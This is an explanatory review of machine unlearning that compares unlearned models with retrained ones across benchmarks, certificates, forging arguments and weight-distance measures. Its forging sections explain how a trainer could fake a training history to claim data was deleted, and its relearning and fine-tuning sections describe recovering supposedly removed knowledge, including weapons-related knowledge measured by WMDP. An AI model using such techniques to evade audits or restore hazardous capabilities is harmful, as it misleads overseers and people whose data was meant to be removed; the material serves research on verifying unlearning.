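# Do Unlearned Models Match Retrained Ones? Evidence from Model Weights, Relearning, Adversarial Attacks and Fine-Tuning

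## What unlearning tries to achieve and why retraining is the standard

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of some training data from a machine-learning model after training. Deleting the data itself, such as a photograph on a server, does not change a model already trained on it. Training gradually adjusts a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the effect of any one example ends up spread across many of them. The network therefore contains no separate record of each example that could simply be deleted.

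Research on machine unlearning began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data, and *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), interprets that duty as covering the data's influence on trained models as well as the stored copies. Later uses include removing mislabelled or poisoned examples, copyrighted books, or knowledge in a large language model that would help somebody build a weapon.

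### The original, retrained and unlearned models

Take an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Suppose that 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures have to go. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran experiments on this very case. The 500 pictures are the forget set and the other 49,500 are the retain set. Three models matter:

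- The original model is the classifier trained on all 50,000 photographs.
- The retrained model comes from the same training procedure, run from the beginning on the retain set alone. Siddiqui and colleagues start it from the same random initial weights as the original.
- The unlearned model is the original after some cheaper procedure has altered its weights to make it resemble the retrained model.

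Retraining is the standard because the retrained model is trained without the 500 photographs, so nothing in its weights can derive from them, and nobody has to run a test to establish this. Papers often call the retrained model the gold standard or the oracle. Retraining a small classifier takes little computation, but retraining a large language model for every deletion request is not feasible.

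Exact unlearning removes the influence of the forget set completely. Retraining does this, as does a variant that needs less computation, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models whose shards contained deleted data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this variant still needs a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case and that its special architecture sometimes lowers performance. Approximate unlearning is faster but matches retraining imperfectly. A few approximate methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining, but according to *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), they need too much computation for modern language models. The methods commonly used on deep networks have no such guarantee, so how closely they match retraining has to be tested empirically.

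Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give the goal a definition. Feed the same m test inputs to the unlearned model u and the retrained model r, and average the squared distance between their predictions:

d(u, r) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖u(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ)‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if d is at most some small tolerance ε. The formula does not include the models' weights, so two models could satisfy it even if their weights differ considerably.

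*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to using retraining as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so reaching a retrained model's weights does not show that any unlearning took place. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with slightly different settings produces a different model, so failing to match one particular retrained model does not show that unlearning failed. Yu and colleagues add that developers now train language models in stages, and that the order of the stages changes the result. These points weaken the idea that there is a single correct set of weights, but they do much less to weaken the case for using a retrained model, which is known to be free of the forget set, as the experimental control for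 every measurement.

### Deleting examples and removing capabilities

In the airplane example, we know every picture to delete, and success means matching a model retrained without them. Much of the interest in unlearning for language models is in removing an ability. For example, a developer wants a model that cannot help with a bioweapon, but nobody can list all the training text that contributes to that ability, because it is scattered through textbooks, papers and web pages that also teach ordinary biology.

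Siddiqui and colleagues explain why experiments on this second aim are harder to interpret. No clear line separates forbidden biology from permissible biology. Measurements of what a language model knows depend on how the experimenter words the questions. A model can also infer facts that its training text never stated, so a correct answer after unlearning doesn't necessarily mean the unlearning failed. The retrained model is undefined until someone decides which documents to leave out, and any version of it, such as a model trained from the start on filtered data, is an approximation.

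How much forgetting is enough also depends on the aim. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set to match the retrained model's, to protect against membership inference. In this attack, somebody uses a model's behaviour on an example to work out whether the example was in the training data. Unusually high error on one person's record can reveal that the record was used in training and later removed. For removing harmful biases, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest error possible. Dangerous capabilities are closer to the bias case, since few developers would mind a model that did worse on weapons questions than a retrained one. The retrained model is still useful there because it shows how much ability a model has when it was never trained on the data.

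### The methods

Most approximate methods are short runs of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) with an unusual loss, the number that training reduces. For a language model, the usual loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text it is given.

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that if the model learned the forget set by descending on the loss, ascending should roughly reverse that. But the loss has no upper limit, and the procedure has no built-in stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the rest of what the model learned.

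Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It borrows from a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half, with the forget set in that role. Its update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight

w = 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + qᵝ)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the forget-set text, q is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. At the outset p equals q, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. As p falls, w shrinks towards zero and the pushing fades.

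In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to the q in that formula. The original model had memorised some forget-set examples thoroughly and others barely at all, but NPO pushes both far below their starting point. This wastes effort on the barely memorised examples and does too little to the thoroughly memorised ones. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the loss and penalises the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), with a margin term (*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, 2026).

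Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the two parts of its loss. The first pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, while the second keeps activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model.

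SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, treats the original model as a teacher and a copy as a student. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set. Doing both at once made training oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, then finishes with extra retain passes.

Random labelling, the crudest of these methods, gives each forget-set example a random label and trains the model on it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to mimic a model that never saw the data, since it leads to nearly uniform predictions. The resemblance is doubtful for photographs, because a classifier that never trained on a given airplane picture will usually still recognise the airplane.

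None of these losses uses the retrained model, because whoever is doing the unlearning does not have one. The losses set the direction of change from the original model, but the stopping point depends on settings and judgement. An add-on to SCRUB tries to choose this point better. It saves a copy of the model after each pass, measures the final model's error on fresh examples of the same kind as the forget set, and rewinds to the copy whose forget-set error is closest to that figure. The error on fresh examples stands in for the error a retrained model would have on the forget set.

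### What counts as the retrained model in TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks recur throughout the work on language models, and "retrained" does not mean the same in all of them.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned the language models Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the whole collection, and the task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the models could only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

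TOFU's comparison model is a pretrained language model that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on the remaining authors only. They call it a "retain model" because they did not train it from scratch, though later papers, including Fan and colleagues', call it "Retrain". To compare it with an unlearned model, the benchmark computes both models' truth ratios for every forget-set question. The truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution, and its p-value is the forgetting score. A high score means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Even so, all four methods in the original paper failed on the smallest task, forgetting two authors, with p-values below 0.05.

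MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles as the forget set in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. Lee and colleagues took a base model that had not been trained on this text and fine-tuned it twice, once on the forget and retain sets together and once on the retain set alone. They use the second model as the retrained model, which is the same shortcut TOFU takes.

Repeating only the fine-tuning without the forget set is a valid shortcut, because the forget set entered the original model only at that stage. The resulting model has never been trained on it. But the original and retrained models share the same pretraining, so their weights should be much closer together than those of two models trained from scratch. Findings about weights may therefore not carry over between models retrained this way and models retrained from scratch. The setting also makes unlearning easier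 in one respect, because the unwanted material was added last and in a short burst, while private data in a real language model may have entered at any point in a very long training run.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has no retrained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its final version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions and presents RMU as a method for lowering the score. The forget set consists of biology papers used in creating the questions and cybersecurity documents from GitHub, which Li and colleagues present as an approximation of the hazardous knowledge. The retain set is Wikitext, which contains general encyclopedia text. They compared RMU with three other unlearning methods.

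Without a retrained model, the natural baseline is chance, which is 25% on questions with four options. In an early version of the paper, a forerunner of RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions. Nobody knows what Zephyr would have scored if it had been trained without those biology papers. Its knowledge of general biology might have kept it well above 25%, in which case a score near chance is far below what retraining would produce. A score near chance also doesn't show whether the knowledge has left the weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still unlearns with the supplied documents against Wikitext and counts lower accuracy as better.

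### Why equal accuracy proves little

Comparing an unlearned classifier's accuracy on the 500 forgotten photographs with the retrained model's is almost useless as a test of unlearning if the photographs are a random draw from the airplane class. Most airplane photographs look alike, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that the retrained model classified nearly all of a random forget set correctly without having trained on any of it. The original model does too, so a procedure that changed nothing would pass. The original and retrained models differ in accuracy only on unusual pictures, which a model tends to get wrong unless it trained on them.

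A similar effect shows up in text. MUSE scores a model's answers about the forget set from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. On the news articles, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained model scored 33.1, even though the retrained model had never trained on those articles. Models unlearned with plain gradient ascent or plain NPO scored 0, far below the retrained model. They also scored 0 on the retained articles, so both methods had wrecked the model.

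An unlearned model can match the retrained model on one measure and differ greatly from it on another. Who's Harry Potter, one of the methods in the MUSE benchmark, adjusts a model's output probabilities using a second model that has overfitted to the forget set. On a test of copying the news articles word for word, it scored 19.7, close to the retrained model's 20.8. But it scored 109.6 on the benchmark's privacy measure, which compares how well a membership inference attack works on the two models. A score of 0 on this measure is a match, and Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 points either way.

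Xu and colleagues argue that retraining language models costs too much, so most studies rely on proxies such as task accuracy instead. They caution that a drop in accuracy can come from a shallow change that leaves the model's internal features nearly intact.

### Three comparisons and a fair relearning test

Researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one in three ways. They can compare outputs, using accuracy, full prediction probabilities or membership inference. They can compare the models internally, by the distance between their weights, the shape of the loss around those weights and the features their layers compute. Or they can train both models a little further and compare how they change. Further training can expose traces of the forgotten data that do not show in the outputs, and it does not require a theory of where in the weights those traces are stored.

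Relearning results are easy to misread. When an unlearned model is fine-tuned on part of the forget set and its accuracy on the forgotten material rises, some of that rise is ordinary learning. A model that never had the knowledge would also improve if trained on relevant examples. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores the original model's performance on the forget set. Their definition doesn't include a comparison with a retrained model, and in the harshest version of their test the fine-tuning data is the forget set itself. A full recovery there could mean that the knowledge had survived or that the model learned it again.

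Siddiqui and colleagues use the retrained model as a control. They fine-tune the unlearned and retrained models in the same way, on the retain set plus a few of the forgotten photographs (or none at all), and then measure accuracy on the forgotten photographs they held back. The unlearned model should gain no more accuracy than the retrained model does. If both start at 48% and the retrained model ends at 52%, an unlearned model that also ends at 52% passes, but one that ends at 95% must have kept information that the retrained model never had.

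Siddiqui and colleagues state the criterion both as a limit on the increase in accuracy and as a limit on the final accuracy. These agree only when the unlearned and retrained models start at the same accuracy, because an unlearned model that starts far below the retrained one can gain more and still finish lower. Damage can also be mistaken for deletion, since a model ruined by gradient ascent may regain very little accuracy from a brief fine-tuning run. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues always plot accuracy on the forgotten photographs against accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

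## Mathematical arguments about matching a retrained model

A proof that an unlearned model matches a retrained one can apply to every possible fine-tuning run, including those not included in a relearning test. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, which deep networks often don't satisfy.

### Forging: the same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proves that two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly the same weights. The paper shows how a company that has to prove it removed someone's data from a model could provide that proof without changing the weights.

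Their argument starts from stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the weights that would reduce its loss, and applies the average of those changes. A different batch with the same average therefore leads to the same next set of weights. This allows the company to do what Thudi and colleagues call forging. It can go through its training records and replace every batch that contained the person's data with one that did not but has the same average. The result is a complete training history that ends at the same weights and never uses the data.

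The averages will rarely match exactly, so the argument needs a tolerance. Somebody who repeats a training step on another machine gets slightly different numbers because of rounding, and therefore has to accept a step whose result lands within some small distance τ of the recorded weights. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single random example, summed over all the weights, and let b be the batch size. The average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average lies τ or more from its expected value is at most

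σ² / (bτ²)

Two batches that each lie within τ of the expected value lie within 2τ of each other, even if they have no examples in common. As the batch size b grows, the probability of such a match approaches 1 for any fixed τ. Thudi and colleagues conclude that if a trainer can choose the batch size and keep drawing fresh data, almost any dataset is part of a larger one that the trainer can forge using a completely separate dataset.

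They also tried it on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits. For each training step that had used the deleted example, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data.

Thudi and colleagues infer that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure that produced the model, and that an outsider must be able to audit that procedure. Neither the weights nor an ordinary training log is enough to prove unlearning, because the company that trained the model can forge the log.

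### Replies to forging

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when it is honestly recomputed. For a LeNet on MNIST with batches of 100, the variation was about 10⁻⁸, so an error of 10⁻⁶ is about 100 times larger. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least four orders of magnitude above the honest variation in 32-bit and standard 16-bit arithmetic. Replacing a single example in a large batch was easier. Some of those forged steps had errors within a factor of ten of the variation, but others were nearly five orders of magnitude above it, and the forger has to avoid detection at every step that used the example.

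Suliman and colleagues also discuss a stricter position from Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error, since the same hardware, software and random seeds should reproduce a computation exactly. Suliman and colleagues think this is unrealistic when the original hardware is gone. When they recomputed an honest history on a different graphics card, the result could differ by 10⁻⁶, about the size of Thudi and colleagues' forging error. A verifier without the right hardware may therefore have to choose between rejecting honest companies and accepting some forgeries.

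Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how many data points would work as substitutes. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of that set shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance, and their general bound shrinks much faster for data with many dimensions. Random sampling is therefore very unlikely to find a close substitute. A forger could construct one, but Dixit and colleagues expect it to look unlike real data, and a statistical test on the supposed training batches could then expose it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove facts about a computation without revealing the data, and adds defences against two published forging attacks.

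These replies make it harder to pass off a false training history, but they don't refute the logical point that a set of weights carries no record of how it was produced. Even if some run without the data could have produced these weights, such a run may be extremely unlikely, because honest retraining draws its batches at random. A better definition would compare the probability of getting the weights from training with the data and from training without it.

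### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning makes that comparison. Training starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, so retraining many times gives many different models. Training on all the data and then unlearning, many times over, gives another collection. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, require the two collections to be statistically close. Let U be the weights of an unlearned model and R the weights of a reference model made without the forget set. For every set O of possible weights,

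P(U ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ O) + δ

P(R ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ O) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. Larger values allow them to differ more. The inequalities come from differential privacy, which uses them to limit how much a published result can depend on one person's record.

R can also be a retrained model that has gone through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set, as in Koloskova and colleagues' definition. This reference contains nothing from the forget set, but the procedure may have damaged it. A procedure that set every weight to zero would satisfy the definition perfectly, because the result is the same with or without the forget set. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) therefore warns against relying on a certificate without also analysing whether the resulting model is correct.

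The definition also assumes that the developer ran the certified procedure. Thudi and colleagues make this point and say that certified methods need an audit too.

### What a certificate implies for later fine-tuning

Closeness in this sense survives anything done to the model later. This is called the post-processing property. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model with the data, learning rate, number of steps and random seed all fixed, and succeeds if the fine-tuned model answers 90% of the forget-set questions correctly. The starting weights alone then determine whether the attack succeeds. The inequalities hold for every set of weights, including the set from which the attack succeeds. If the seed is chosen at random instead, they hold for each seed and so for the average over seeds.

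Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of reference models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models on which it succeeds is at most

e^0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6%. The fine-tuning data may even include part of the forget set, because both kinds of model get the same treatment. A certificate with small ε and δ therefore implies that the model will do about as well as its reference on Siddiqui and colleagues' relearning test, for every possible recipe. With a larger ε the guarantee is much weaker. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the values in Koloskova and colleagues' experiments, the same calculation allows success on 13.6% of unlearned models.

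Closeness of outputs does not guarantee that two models will respond similarly to further training. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and multiply its input by ab. One copy has a = 0 and b = 10, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output zero for every input, so they satisfy retrain equivalence perfectly. Each copy then trains for one step to output 1 when the input is 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. In the first copy, a rises to 0.1 and the output becomes exactly 1. In the second, a rises to only 0.001 and the output becomes 0.0001.

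*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly notes that two procedures can match on one error figure without producing similar distributions of models. It also shows that a certificate can conflict with the aim of removing as much knowledge as possible. Suppose retrained models answer half of a set of weapons questions correctly, and the developer wants the unlearned model to score 25%, the guessing rate. With δ = 0, the second inequality requires 0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0.25, so ε must be at least ln 2 (about 0.69). If the developer insists on ε = 0.1, the unlearned model must still answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

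The guarantee also fails if the attacker has the original model, because it limits only what the unlearned weights reveal on their own. This could easily happen with open weights, since users may have downloaded the original before the developer released the unlearned version. The attacker can then use the original, or compare the two sets of weights to find out what the developer deleted.

### How far certificates reach in deep networks

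For a long time the proofs worked mainly for convex losses, such as the one used in logistic regression, which have a single valley. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and *SoK* (2026), a survey, calls this a key barrier to certification. It lists several ways around this, including gradient descent with added noise and approximate Newton updates, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted data.

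Koloskova and colleagues' method belongs to the noisy kind and needs no assumptions about the loss. It works as follows:

1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most a set limit.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise to the weights at every step.
3. Once the noise has brought ε and δ down to their targets, fine-tune normally to recover accuracy.

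Each noisy step makes a model that was once trained on the forget set harder to distinguish from one that was not. The post-processing property means that normal fine-tuning afterwards cannot undo this.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a network with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and one with 20,000 for CIFAR-10, deleting a random 10% of the data. The CIFAR-10 network reached 50% accuracy after 23 epochs (passes through the data), while retraining took 30. They also tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network, but froze its pretrained layers and unlearned only a small three-layer network on top. This was enough to certify the whole model because the frozen layers had been trained on public data. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the model reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, only slightly fewer than the 34 needed for retraining. They acknowledge that the method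 gets harder to apply as the number of weights grows.

The reason is that every weight receives noise. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation s, the noise vector across d weights has length of about s√d, while the cap on the gradient stays the same. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows this effect in a small vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% once noisy fine-tuning began. Another 300 steps of normal fine-tuning did not restore it.

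Dolgova and Stich also argue that the guarantee itself is part of the problem. Koloskova and colleagues' proof covers any starting weights within the length limit, including random ones. Suppose the procedure turns a fully trained model into an accurate unlearned model in far fewer steps than retraining needs. The guarantee then implies that the same procedure, started from random weights, produces a similarly accurate model in the same number of steps, which would be a faster way to retrain. So no method with so broad a guarantee can ensure both good accuracy and a real saving over the fastest possible retraining. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* reaches a related result: if the security proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, unlearning cannot provably outperform retraining. Koloskova and colleagues did measure savings, but only against one particular way of retraining.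 If Dolgova and Stich's argument is right, some of those savings should also be available by starting the noisy procedure from random weights.

Dolgova and Stich's own method divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. It also replaces the worst-case length limit with an estimate, from ten pairs of training runs, of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. When they deleted one class of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and unlearning took less than a minute instead of 46 minutes. This is a large improvement, but the certificate now depends on the estimated distance. If the true distance is larger than estimated, the true ε is also larger than the certificate states. Each new kind of deletion request also needs a new estimate.

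Another difficulty is that the developer may no longer have the training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a substitute dataset to estimate the model that retraining would have produced, then adds noise to mask the error in that estimate. The bound on the error grows with the difference between the substitute and real data.

These experiments use image classifiers, the largest of which have millions of weights, while language models have billions. Nobody has yet shown that a language model would still be useful with noise added to that many weights. Language models, where relearning causes most concern, therefore lack the strongest mathematical assurance against it.

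### Why the order of training matters

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO come with no formal guarantee of matching a retrained model. In their plain forms they compute gradients only on the forget set, and Yu and colleagues call such methods local. Local methods are fast because their running time doesn't depend on the size of the retain set. They also ignore the order in which the model learned its training data, and Yu and colleagues argue that this prevents them from reliably reaching a retrained model.

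Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage minimises the squared error on its own dataset plus a penalty for moving away from the weights that the previous stage produced. Because of the penalty, a model trained on A and then B ends at different weights from one trained on B and then A, except by a coincidence of probability zero. Both models then undergo gradient ascent with step size η on the same k forget-set examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X. Let Δₜ be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. The correct answers enter both updates in the same way and cancel out, which leaves

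Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

In directions that have nothing to do with the forget-set inputs, XᵀX is zero and the difference stays as it was. In the other directions every step multiplies it by a factor above 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, on a large enough random test set and after enough steps, the average squared distance d between the two models' predictions satisfies

d ≥ c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the initial difference and the test inputs, and ρ is a positive number that measures how strongly gradient ascent amplifies that difference. If both models were close to the same retrained model, they would also be close to each other, so once d is large enough, at least one of them cannot be close to the retrained model.

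The one-dimensional case shows what happens. Suppose the correct answer to the forgotten question is 0, and that the two models predict 0.05 and −0.05, a gap of 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes each prediction away from the correct answer, and if each step multiplies the error by 1.2, the gap after 20 steps is

0.1 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 3.8

The models now predict about 1.9 and −1.9, so no single retrained model can be near both. Their predictions started on opposite sides of the answer by a tiny margin that came only from the order of training, and gradient ascent amplified that difference.

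After three steps, though, the gap is only 0.17. The gap grows exponentially because gradient ascent has no stopping point, and the theorem does not rule out that a short run would bring both models within tolerance. It also does not specify which retrained model is the target. If retraining also happens in stages, its result depends on the order too. Each unlearned model could then in principle match a retrained model that shares its history, since the theorem rules out only that both match the same one.

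### Four training orders in Llama and Qwen models

Yu and colleagues' experiments address both gaps. They fine-tuned five pretrained language models (three Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 14 billion weights) in four stages: general instructions, the invented authors from TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in that order, but the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The refusals then served as the forget set. Leaving out the refusal stage gives the same training sequence in all four cases, so here the four models share one retrained model as their target.

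Yu and colleagues unlearned the refusals for one epoch with each of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. They scored forgetting by how far the average log-probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings fell. The scores for gradient ascent were:

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
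| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The two largest models have low scores partly because Yu and colleagues unlearned them at half the learning rate. Within each column, only the order of training differs, but the scores vary several-fold. In the largest Qwen model trained on the refusals last, gradient ascent made refusals more likely on average.

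Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had just learned the refusals. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and report one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO. Their scores contain another, Qwen 14B with SimNPO, so the effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Side effects also depended on order. After gradient ascent on Qwen 14B, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems ranged from +6 to −22.5 percentage points across the four orders.

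A smaller experiment tested whether models forgot an idea or only one wording of it. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two differently worded offers to help for each of 40 unsafe requests, training on the three replies in all six possible orders. They then used unlearning to remove one of the offers. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted offer first, both offers became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely, so a test of that exact wording alone would have shown success in all six orders.

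These results are good evidence that training order affects local unlearning within a few steps, before a model collapses. They are weaker evidence about the distance to a retrained model, because Yu and colleagues did not measure it and instead argue that models that diverge this much cannot all match one target. Most of the results also come from a single run. In a repeat of the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four random seeds, the differences between orders were clear in the first steps, but the uncertainty grew as unlearning continued.

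### Methods outside the impossibility result

Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their claim: those that use retain-set data, those that change the original training to prepare for later deletion, and certified methods that need stronger access to the model or data. The first exclusion covers many current methods, including gradient difference, SCRUB and RMU. These methods may still depend on training order, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The proof covers only gradient ascent, so the evidence for NPO and SimNPO is experimental.

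Using only the forget set causes a further problem, even when the training order is fixed. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers datasets that produce the same model before a deletion but different models after it. In a toy version, the model is just the median of the dataset. The datasets {0, 5, 10} and {4, 5, 10} both have median 5, but after deleting the 10, the first has median 2.5 and the second 4.5. Somebody who knows only the original median and the deleted number cannot tell which new median is right. The missing information has to come from the retain set or from what the model has memorised about its training data.

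In simple enough models, a summary of the data can supply that information. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) leaves a large pretrained network unchanged and trains only a final linear layer, by ridge regression. The weights of that layer are

W = (S + γI)⁻¹G

where S and G are sums over the training examples and γ is a fixed constant. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its terms from both sums and recomputes W. The result equals retraining exactly, and since the order of addition doesn't affect a sum, neither the order of training nor the order of deletions matters. The theorem of Yu and colleagues does not apply because there are no stages that pull the weights towards earlier ones, and because S and G carry information about the retain set. The guarantee covers only the final layer, so if the frozen network saw the deleted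 example during its own pretraining, whatever it learned there remains.

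## Measured distances between model weights

The most direct way to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one is to subtract their weights. If u and r are the two models' weights, each a long list of numbers, the Euclidean distance between them is

v = ‖u − r‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call this the verification error and propose that approximate unlearning should minimise it, because a model's weights determine its outputs. As v shrinks to zero, so does the difference between the two models' outputs on any fixed dataset. Under further assumptions, including batches of a single example, a small average v also keeps the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights close together. A survey by Li, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects*, likewise describes approximate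 unlearning as aiming for parameters indistinguishable from the retrained model's.

Thudi and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of v. Computing it requires the retrained model, and anyone who has that model could simply use it. Rounding errors alone can change the final weights. There is no agreed value of v below which unlearning has succeeded, and forging means that even identical weights don't prove that the trainer left the data out.

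A smaller v doesn't reliably mean better privacy either. Thudi and colleagues compared v with a membership inference score for the deleted example, using 27 sets of original, retrained and unlearned models. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

### Estimating the distance without retraining

To avoid needing the retrained model, Thudi and colleagues write out, or unroll, the steps of stochastic gradient descent. Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient of the loss on batch i at weights w, and let η be the learning rate. The first two steps are

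w₁ = w₀ − ηg₀(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − ηg₁(w₁)

The second gradient depends on w₁, which already contains the effect of the first batch. A Taylor expansion around the starting weights separates the two effects:

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η[g₀(w₀) + g₁(w₀)] + η²H₁g₀(w₀)

Here H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the loss on the second batch. Over many steps, the result is still a sum of gradients at the starting weights plus curvature terms, through which earlier batches change the effect of later ones.

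Deleting an example from the plain sum is easy. The example appears once in each of m epochs, so with batch size b the developer adds back ηm/b times its gradient at w₀, which Thudi and colleagues call single gradient unlearning. But removing the example from even the largest curvature term requires about as many matrix-vector products as there were training steps, and each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With batches of one example, this takes as much computation as training again.

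They therefore leave the curvature terms in place and estimate their size after t steps:

e = η²σ‖wₜ − w₀‖₂ · (t − 1)/2

σ is the largest singular value of the second-derivative matrix, averaged over training. A developer can compute e, called the unlearning error, before unlearning anything. The power of the learning rate η looks too high by one, because the derivation replaces a sum of gradients with a change in weights without dividing by η. If the learning rate is fixed, the extra factor multiplies every value of e by the same constant, so correlations don't change.

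Across 160 training setups, the correlation between e and v was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. However, the two differ greatly in size. For DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, e was 85.1 and v was 4.35. The estimate is therefore useful for ranking training setups but not for finding the actual distance.

Thudi and colleagues then add a training penalty that keeps the final weights closer to the starting ones. For DistilBERT, one setting of the penalty reduced v to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty cut e from 132 to 11.5, but test accuracy fell from 77% to 35%, so a small error can simply mean that the model learned little.

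The retrained models in these experiments were also unusually close to the originals by design. Each retrained model continued training from the same weights as the original, on the same batches in the same order, but skipped the first batch. In most setups, the shared weights came from earlier training on the full dataset, so v measured how well the method undid one training step, not the distance to a model that had never seen those examples.

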